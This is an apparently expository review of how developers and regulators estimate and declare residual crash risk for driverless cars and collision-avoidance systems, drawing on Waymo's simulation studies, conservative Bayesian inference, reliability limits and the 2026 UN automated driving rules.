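The estimate depends on how the engineers define a type. If they count a mattress and a sofa on the road as separate types, they will find more types that occurred once than if they count both as furniture. The estimate also holds only while the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, so it does not apply to a new city or to a winter in which the test fleet never drove. It measures how often new surprises occur but not how much harm they do.

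Generative simulators can add situations that a fleet has not met. Waymo (2026) describes a world model that produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a reckless driver leaving the road. Waymo adapted the model from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and says this lets it "explore situations never directly observed by our fleet" (quoted in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*). This makes the model useful for finding failures, but to include a tornado in an estimate of p, a tester would still need to know how often cars meet one and have evidence that the generated sensor data resemble what the car would record.

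### Simulated outcomes of human takeovers

Waymo has published two studies in which simulation replaced part of the real record. The first, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators ready to take over, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, up to September 2020. An operator who takes over may prevent a crash, so counting only actual crashes would make the controller look too safe.

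For each takeover, the researchers restarted the same version of the driving software from the car's recorded position and speed, and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. Recorded road users cannot respond to the simulated car, so an overlap did not always mean a crash. When paths overlapped, the researchers replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of human collision avoidance, which gave one fixed response to each situation.

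More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, which together with 18 actual contacts made 47 events. These ranged from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to crashes that would set off airbags. The company expected none to cause severe injuries. Nearly all involved an error or traffic violation by someone else.

The simulated results depend heavily on assumptions about how other road users behave. In one simulation, a driver came towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road at night. The car stopped, and the other driver hit it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that this driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted, whereas an alert driver might have swerved. They acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some events that were harmless in simulation might have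 ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest assigning a probability to each possible outcome instead of choosing one.

### Simulated replacements in fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which lies within Waymo's service area. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one human driver at a time. In 52 of the 91 simulations, the software replaced the driver who started the conflict, and in the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond.

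The software avoided all 52 crashes when it took the initiator's place. In the responder's place, it prevented 82% of crashes, made 10% less severe and left 8% about as severe. In every crash in that last group, another vehicle struck the car from behind.

These percentages cannot be turned into a crash rate, because the sample contains only situations in which people crashed. It omits those that a person would handle easily but the software would not. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the software prevents 90% of them. If it also causes one new fatal crash per 100 million miles, its total of 1.1 is worse than the human rate. Scanlon and colleagues similarly note that a widely deployed system may have a different collection of crashes, so their results are not a comprehensive estimate of its effect on safety. They also simulated only one outcome per case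 and did not model the uncertainty in reconstructions made from police records.

### The crash record

The 82% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo compares its counts with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash with a reported injury | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
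|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The benchmark comes from police reports, adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report and for the areas where Waymo drives most.

The independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even very minor contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according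 to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

The 68% reduction varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied and warn that reading every description by hand will not be possible as fleets grow.

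The pattern of crashes broadly agrees with the earlier simulations. In the reconstructed fatal crashes, the software could do nothing about some drivers who hit its car from behind. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers, but other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often. The 2020 study contained no actual or simulated crashes in which the car left the road or hit a fixed object, and single-vehicle crashes have remained very rare in service.

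The rates agree less well. The 2020 study and the later record both count crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle:

| Airbag crashes per million miles | 2020 study, actual only | 2020 study, actual and simulated | In service to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.49 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Angled or at an intersection | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Rear-end | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The total of 1.30 is based on only eight events and has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 2.6, but even the lower end is about twice the later rate, which is 0.30 in Phoenix alone. The software may have improved, particularly at intersections, or the simulated drivers may have been too slow to avoid the car. The cities and the exact definitions of crash types also differ. The published figures do not show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

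The 2020 figure described the 2019 software and was not a forecast. The later record compares the cars with human drivers, not with an earlier prediction. To test a simulated probability directly, a developer would have to publish a predicted crash rate before release, with its uncertainty and the software version, and then compare it with the crashes that followed. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) holds that neither simulation nor driving alone is enough to decide whether a system is ready.

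A published forecast would be easiest to check for common, minor crashes. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 150 million miles would produce about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Checking a forecast for serious injuries and deaths would take far longer. The record to June 2026 contains about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, compared with 58 for the human benchmark. This is strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers, but it is consistent with a 14-fold range of forecasts, from about 0.002 to 0.03 such crashes per million miles.

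## How does an estimate become a declared residual risk?

A developer turns a simulated failure probability into a residual risk by multiplying it by exposure, then adding allowances for errors in the simulator and for hazards it does not model. The result means little unless the developer also declares the conditions under which it holds. According to Waymo's *safe to deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its system is ready.

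### What the declaration must state

Suppose a developer wants to release a driverless taxi in one city. An outsider could check its claim only if the declaration contained at least these entries:

| Entry | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Software version | Release 5.2, on one model of car with one set of sensors |
| Operational design domain | One city, roads up to 40 miles per hour, no snow |
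| Hazards covered | Close cut-ins, pedestrians stepping out, vehicles running red lights |
| Exposure | 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005 encounters per hour |
| Severity | Injury to anyone, with every simulated crash counted as an injury |
| Upper confidence bound | About 4 injury crashes per million hours |
| Assumptions about the simulator | Real crash probabilities are at most three times the simulated ones |
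| Allowance for unmodelled hazards | 3 injury crashes per million hours |
| Events that void the declaration | New software, 80 red-light encounters in 10,000 hours, or two injury crashes from unlisted hazards in the first 50,000 hours |

The software version comes first because test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.

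A declared residual risk needs an upper bound because a best estimate can easily be too low. When Arief and colleagues tested their traffic-sign classifier at the higher noise level, the Deep IS estimate was 9% lower than the crude Monte Carlo estimate, while the Deep-PrAE upper bound was ten times higher. An estimate is more useful for choosing between two controllers, since loose bounds may rank them wrongly.

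The last entry requires the developer to keep monitoring after release. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes monitoring for departures from the modelled system and environment. The developer can use the declared numbers to set limits for this monitoring. At a declared exposure of 0.005 red-light encounters per hour, the fleet should have about 50 encounters in 10,000 hours. The chance of 80 or more is below one in 10,000, so 80 would be strong evidence that the declared exposure is too low.

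If unlisted hazards cause at most three injury crashes per million hours, the chance of two or more in the first 50,000 hours is about 1%. The chance of at least one is about 14%, so a single crash calls for an investigation but does not contradict the declaration.

### A worked total

For each listed hazard, the developer multiplies the exposure by the upper bound on the crash probability:

| Hazard | Encounters per hour | Bound on crash probability per encounter | Crashes per hour |
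|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Vehicle running a red light | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The simulator may underestimate the risk, so the developer multiplies the total by an assumed sim-to-real factor of 3, which gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The density-ratio bound could justify only the part of this factor that covers errors in the base distribution.

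The test fleet has also driven for one million hours without an injury from any hazard missing from the list. By the rule of three, such hazards could still injure people up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. This bound requires that the hours represent ordinary service and that the developer has worked out what would have happened whenever a human operator took over. The full total is then

1.05 × 10⁻⁶ + 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

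About three quarters of this comes from unlisted hazards, and more simulation of the listed ones cannot reduce that part. Even if the developer proved that the three listed hazards never cause a crash, the total would fall only to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Ten million clean test hours would instead reduce the total to 1.35 × 10⁻⁶, but a hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 11 years to complete them.

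At an average of 25 miles per hour, the total equals about 16 injury crashes per 100 million miles. This is well below the RAND benchmark of 77 reported injuries, but about 15 times the human death rate of 1.09. The calculation does not rule out that most of these crashes would be fatal, so the declaration supports a claim about injuries but not about deaths.

### How the confidence levels combine

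Suppose the three simulated bounds and the bound on unlisted hazards each have 95% confidence. If the sim-to-real factor is large enough, the total can be too low only if at least one of the four bounds is too low. The chance of that is at most 4 × 5%, or 20%, whether or not the errors are related. The developer can therefore claim at least 80% confidence in the total, but not 95%.

To reach 95% confidence overall, the developer can divide the permitted 5% among the four bounds. It makes sense to give most of it to the road test, because simulated runs are cheaper than road hours. With 4% for the road test and a third of 1% for each simulation, the allowance for unlisted hazards rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the total to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. The simulations then need about 1.9 times as many failure-free runs to support the same bounds, which for cut-ins means 2.9 million runs instead of 1.5 million.

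Adding upper bounds overstates the risk slightly, because the simulated estimates are unlikely to all be at their upper bounds at once. If half of each simulated bound is a margin for error and the errors are independent, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The simulated total before the factor of 3 then falls from 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which hardly affects the result. Errors in exposure matter even less here, because a million test hours would contain about 5,000 red-light encounters, enough to measure their frequency to within 3%.

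The factor of 3 is harder to include because it comes from judgement instead of sampling. A developer might be 90% sure that it is large enough, which is a degree of belief about one simulator. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this good would occur at most 5% of the time. Subtracting 5% for sampling and 10% for the simulator to claim 85% confidence makes sense only if both figures are degrees of belief. Bayesian inference allows this by expressing the sampling uncertainty as a degree of belief too.

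### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference begins with a prior distribution, which expresses what an assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can rarely justify a complete one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore require only two beliefs about X, the probability of a fatal failure per mile:

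- With probability θ, X is no higher than an engineering goal, ε.
- X is certainly no lower than a very small floor, p_l, because even a perfect controller cannot prevent every catastrophic hardware failure.

Many prior distributions agree with these two beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that X is at most p. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst case concentrates all belief on two values, a and b. After k failures in n miles, and for any p above ε, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

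θaᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θaᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

Here a is the rate between p_l and ε that makes the test record least likely, and b is the rate above p that makes it most likely. With no failures, a equals ε and b lies just above p. Setting the confidence equal to a target c and solving for n gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)]/(p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND question of how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. They set p at the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and ε at a hundredth of that. For 95% confidence, the formula gives:

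| Belief before the test that the goal is met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The RAND calculation required 275 million miles. The last row shows the danger of the method, since an assessor who is already 95% sure does not need to test anything. Simulation can help justify θ, and so can verifying a simple backup system that stops the car when the learned controller fails. But these beliefs never support a bound below ε, however many miles the fleet drives.

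The same inference could reduce the allowance for unlisted hazards in the taxi example. If the developer were 90% sure before the road test that these hazards injure people less than once in 10 million hours, a million clean hours would reduce the allowance from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.85 × 10⁻⁶ and bring the total to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. However, it is hard to see what evidence could make anyone that sure about hazards nobody has listed.

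A fleet that needed 69 million miles without a death would need about 1.6 billion with one, because the worst case then sets a at the floor, where a death is least likely. That figure uses Zhao and colleagues' floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement would be about 0.9 billion miles. The requirement therefore depends on the choice of floor, for which there is little evidence.

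The detail in the failure record matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. An assessor who sets a minimum only for the total failure probability cannot rule out the possibility that a good monitor never intervenes unnecessarily. A single unnecessary intervention in the log then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it.

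If the log records only "one failure", the same assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough successful decisions, so the less detailed record leads to the more optimistic conclusion. If the assessor can justify a separate floor for each type of failure, a finite amount of further testing can restore that confidence even with the detailed log.

### Limits on claims of ultra-high reliability

Some targets are so strict that no feasible test can confirm them without very strong prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* about requirements such as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. They did not consider that number unreasonable, because for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years it means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

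Their argument concerns an observer who begins with no useful beliefs and watches a system run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without failure is only one half. To reach a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, the observer would have to watch 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation, about 114,000 years. An observer who wants a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million-hour median before testing starts.

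Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief. A developer's past successes provide limited support. If all n earlier projects met their targets, an observer who started with no prior knowledge should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target, which is 92% after ten successes. Separate teams can write different versions of the same program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its environment, and that description may be wrong. Combining this evidence strengthens the case, but not by the several orders of magnitude the targets require.

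Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight corresponds to one failure in about 10 billion hours. If 10,000 copies of the system ran continuously, the first failure would occur after 114 years on average.

They also considered extrapolating from the improvement after each repair. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

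Rare-event simulation is only part of the answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the rule for judging each outcome can be trusted.

Even a small doubt of this kind limits how low the claimed failure rate can be. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator misses a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours, the expected failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if a billion simulated hours contain no failures. That rate is a hundred times the aviation target.

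The 2011 article also corrects the misreading that the original paper set a fixed numerical limit for all software. The claim a test can support depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where it is possible, developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

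Road vehicles are easier to assess than aircraft because the human benchmark is less demanding. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just above the 10⁻⁷ threshold below which Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable. A large fleet can eventually drive enough miles to be compared with that rate. Showing that the fleet is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, roughly 100 times what Waymo's driverless cars have driven.

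### How low is low enough?

Under a positive risk balance, the system must cause fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers do. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* writes this as

k_s λ_system < λ_human,

where λ is the rate of injury at a given level of severity and k_s is a safety factor. The condition must hold separately at each of three levels. With a safety factor of 2, the hypothetical taxi's 16 injury crashes per 100 million miles would count as 32, still below 77. The framework excludes crashes that other people cause and the system cannot prevent, so the human figures should exclude them too.

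This criterion is attractive because people are already exposed to human drivers. If a controller would halve the number of deaths, each year of delay to meet a stricter target means more deaths. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point about surgery, where a moderately reliable robot might improve on surgeons who often fail. The choice of benchmark matters, since an average driver in an old car is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new one. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) specifies a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver as the benchmark. It also describes a rule known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones.

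An absolute target sets a maximum rate without comparing the system to people. It suits systems that have no human equivalent, and it doesn't become looser if human drivers get worse. Engineers can also divide it among components, as they do in aircraft. Besides the aviation target, He and colleagues cite one of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. For cars they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of survey respondents found acceptable. They propose lowering the target in steps as the system improves and developers can prove more. This makes an absolute target more practical, but a strict one may still be impossible to verify before release.

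A developer can instead try to show an absence of unreasonable risk by judging several kinds of evidence together, because deaths are too rare to measure before release and a single number can omit important hazards. For example, if a simulator models pedestrians badly, track tests or road driving may reveal the error. But people must decide how much each kind of evidence counts, and outsiders may be unable to check that decision.

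### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo takes this last approach. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria the company uses to approve a release. Six concern how the car drives: collision avoidance, predicted collision rates, blocking traffic, obeying road rules, behaviour near vulnerable road users, and situations that could cause severe injuries. The other six cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, risk management and monitoring in service.

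Several criteria use simulation. In collision-avoidance tests, other road users create a conflict, and Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. To predict collision rates, Waymo combines actual and simulated collisions, as in its 2020 study, and compares the result at each severity level with an adjusted human benchmark. To assess severe situations, Waymo also considers how often engineers discover new ones, which gives some indication of how many remain unknown.

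Waymo does not add these results into one total. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully quantitative sum of risks from such different sources is not currently achievable. This is a fair criticism of the worked total above, which covers only three listed hazards, relies on an assumed factor of 3, and gives no separate figure for a cyberattack or a car stranded on a fast road. But the total's assumptions are visible, so a critic can replace 3 with 10 and see the result rise to 6.5 × 10⁻⁶. A judgement over twelve criteria considers more hazards, but nobody can recalculate it this way.

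Checking is especially hard because the guidelines contain no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after more discussion of how to measure residual risk. At Waymo, each method has an owner who reports the results, and a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets in advance and later decides on the release. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have blocked releases. The team that writes the safety case is separate from those who run the tests, but its reviewers also work for Waymo.

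The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage, and decide how to divide that mileage among cities. A mileage limit doesn't change the rate of harm, but it reduces the total harm if the estimate is too low. At the hypothetical total rate of 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ injury crashes per hour, a mileage limit equivalent to 50,000 hours of driving would keep the expected number of crashes to about 0.2 at most. If the true rate were ten times higher, the expected number would be about 2, and the company could stop before exposing more people.

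### Risk shifted onto particular groups

Average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and a controller would injure 30 of each. Total injuries fall by 40%, but pedestrian injuries rise by 50%. This controller could still meet a positive risk balance criterion, because the criterion separates injuries by severity but not by victim.

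*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds a similar gap in regulation. The rules it examines use human driving as a baseline, and it remains unclear how developers should deal with concerns beyond net accident statistics.

The natural remedy is to apply the criterion to each group separately. Waymo partly does this with its criterion for vulnerable road users, for which it collects notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all its other assessments. But Waymo judges this criterion qualitatively against unpublished targets, so an outsider cannot tell how much extra risk to one group would stop a release. Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes in service does not suggest that risk has shifted from occupants to pedestrians.

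Separate criteria also need more evidence. If a fifth of the people killed are pedestrians, a fleet needs five times as many miles without a pedestrian death to show that pedestrians are at no higher risk than with human drivers. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would become almost 1.4 billion. Dividing the results further by city, age or disability would soon leave too few events to measure. Simulation can produce more encounters for each group, but the declaration then depends on how realistically the simulator models that group.

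### Evidence from earlier software

A software update can introduce a failure that earlier tests could not have found, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for some road testing of every version. However, discarding all earlier evidence after each update would make any strong claim impossible. In the taxi example, the developer could repeat the simulations within days, but the million road hours would have been driven with the old version.

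Updating the controller may hardly affect overall safety if a separate, simpler system catches most of the controller's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues give this as a possible reason to treat the failure rate as constant, but only as a first approximation. A retrained controller may make mistakes that the backup system was not designed to catch.

They also extend conservative Bayesian inference to updates. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. To make the same claim for the new version, the fleet must drive these further miles without a death:

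| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The two requirements are not fully comparable, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal but has only the comparison with the old version to support the new one. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles from the old version even increase the miles the new one needs, because they are evidence that the old version is exceptionally safe, which makes it easier for the new one to be worse. The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city.

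Waymo also uses data from earlier releases if they remain relevant to the new release's behaviour, and checks whether predicted collision performance has worsened. It deploys each release gradually, which produces new evidence while few people are exposed. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this approach, confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction for a limited period ahead. A developer can therefore start a new controller in a small fleet with a modest safety claim, and expand the fleet only as the controller's own record supports a stronger claim.

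## What do regulators and standards accept as evidence?

A developer has to justify its declared residual risk to people outside the company. Aviation authorities accept simulated probabilities as evidence for collision-avoidance systems and set numerical limits. The United Nations rules on automated driving, which governments voted for in June 2026, rely on a safety case instead.

### ACAS X and the risk ratio

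ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested, looks up its instructions in a large table. Its designers used a probabilistic model of aircraft movements to calculate the best instruction for each situation, instead of training the system on data as developers do for most learned controllers. The table was too large for anyone to check entry by entry, so the system's assessment also depended on simulation.

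Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the base distribution from American radar records. They found pairs of aircraft that had come close to each other and extracted their altitudes, speeds, turn rates and climb rates. They then fitted a Bayesian network, a model that gives the probability of each quantity given some of the others. For example, the likely climb rate depends on altitude, because aircraft near an airport are usually climbing or descending. A second network describes how these quantities change during the encounter. Testers can sample from both networks to generate millions of artificial encounters that resemble the real ones.

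The tester simulates each encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system, and calculates

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it).

Suppose 2,000 out of a million encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 150 of those still do, and its instructions cause near collisions in 50 encounters that would not otherwise have had one. The risk ratio is 200/2,000, or 0.1, and a quarter of it comes from those 50.

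Estimating this ratio takes far fewer runs than estimating a failure rate per flight hour, because every run starts with two aircraft already close together. One version of ACAS X was found to have 174 near collisions per million encounters, and at that rate about 575,000 encounters are enough to estimate the ratio's numerator with a relative error of 10%. Some errors in the base distribution also cancel. If close encounters are twice as common in reality as in the model, but otherwise similar, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same.

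The errors do not cancel if the model has the wrong mix of encounters. Suppose the system never prevents near collisions caused by late turns, which make up 1% of the 2,000 in the model but 10% in reality. The true risk ratio is then about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, limits the expected number of collisions with the system as a share of the number without it:

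| The other aircraft | Largest permitted ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no collision-avoidance system | 0.18 |
| Has one, but its pilot does not respond | 0.32 |
| Has one, and its pilot responds | 0.04 |

ICAO also specifies the encounters and the simulated pilots' responses for this test, so a manufacturer cannot pass by choosing easier ones. But real pilots do not always respond as simulated. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance system had instructed one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. A simulation in which both crews always followed the system's instructions could have counted the same encounter as safe.

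This kind of assessment was possible because radar had recorded a lot of air traffic and a few numbers describe most encounters between two aircraft. The system's inputs are also mostly numbers, such as distance and altitude, which are much easier to simulate than camera images. Road traffic has no comparable public record, and a single junction may contain a dozen people who react to one another.

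### The UN rules on automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, voted for two closely matched regulations in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

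The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the group's texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains in its account of the draft global regulation, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the manufacturer must show in its safety case that it has identified and reduced the hazards, validated the system for its operational design domain, and brought any residual risk below the level of "unreasonable risk".

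According to Sidley, the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The June amendments recorded by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include technical values such as limits on deceleration, but no numerical limit on risk. A manufacturer can therefore offer a simulated failure probability as evidence, but it has to argue that the value is low enough.

### The competent and careful driver

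The draft did set a qualitative standard, requiring the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American trade group, supported the regulation but criticized this standard for having no objective measure. It also opposed an absolute rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions, because sensors can be blocked and a car needs distance to stop. It preferred to require the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows for collisions that a properly working system cannot avoid.

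Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the human standard, but does not treat any approach as better than another. Manufacturers may combine approaches, including statistics on human drivers and a model of a reference driver.

Whether the human benchmark includes drunk drivers can decide whether a system passes. Suppose drunk drivers cause 30% of deaths but drive 1% of miles. Excluding them would reduce the earlier benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to 0.77. A system with 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would then be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober driver.

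UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, defines a reference driver for individual scenarios. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, which then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared. If the other car is 6 metres per second slower, the reference driver loses about 11 metres of the gap before the speeds match, so a crash counts as unavoidable if the car cut in closer than that.

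Comparing a system with a reference driver gives a clear pass or fail for one scenario. To calculate a failure probability, the manufacturer also has to know how often each scenario occurs. The comparison also doesn't score how the system behaves in scenarios the reference driver can't handle, where the system might still reduce the speed of impact.

### Credible simulation

The UN rules accept evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests. Simulation evidence must come from a credible toolchain, meaning the linked programs that represent traffic, sensors and the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paragraph added in June requires the manufacturer to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

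This requirement addresses some of the problems with a simulated failure probability. A developer whose simulator contains no snow would have to say so, and an assessor could reject the simulator's results for winter driving. But a developer can document only the limitations it knows about, and an assessor cannot tell from a list of them how far the real failure probability might exceed the simulated one.

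The Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticised the draft's simulation rules as both too detailed, in some cases covering the qualifications of individual staff, and too vague, with no clear benchmark for when validation was sufficient. The lack of a benchmark is the more serious problem for rare failures. A manufacturer that simulates 3 million cut-ins without a crash can put an upper bound of one in a million on the simulated crash probability, but two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

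*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes rules for judging simulation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls these rules general and qualitative. It also criticises them, along with four other frameworks, for assessing models separately instead of as a linked system.

Errors that are each tolerable can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the sensor model detects a pedestrian 0.2 seconds too early and the brake model responds 0.2 seconds too quickly. At 20 metres per second, the simulated car starts to slow 8 metres sooner than the real one would. Comparing only the brake model with a real car's brakes would reveal half of this error.

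In 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, which sets out three levels of qualification for virtual test environments. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard. Qualification concerns whether a simulator is suitable for a stated purpose. An estimate from a qualified simulator can still be far too low if the base distribution is wrong or the search has missed a kind of failure.

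UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any conclusions that go beyond the conditions compared, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). The survey lists as open questions which comparisons are sufficient for a particular claim, how far the results extend, and how the remaining uncertainty should affect a decision to accept the system. GlobalAutoRegs records that governments deciding whether simulation can replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations have also not resolved questions about credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

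### Reporting after release

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder. Authorities can therefore compare the reported events with the assumptions in the safety case.

The value of these reports depends on what counts as an event. The thresholds in the early-2026 draft included an injury that needed medical attention and a vehicle that had to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the injury threshold could include someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy, and that the towing threshold could include a minor bump that disabled a sensor. It wanted thresholds that matched those in existing American crash reports.

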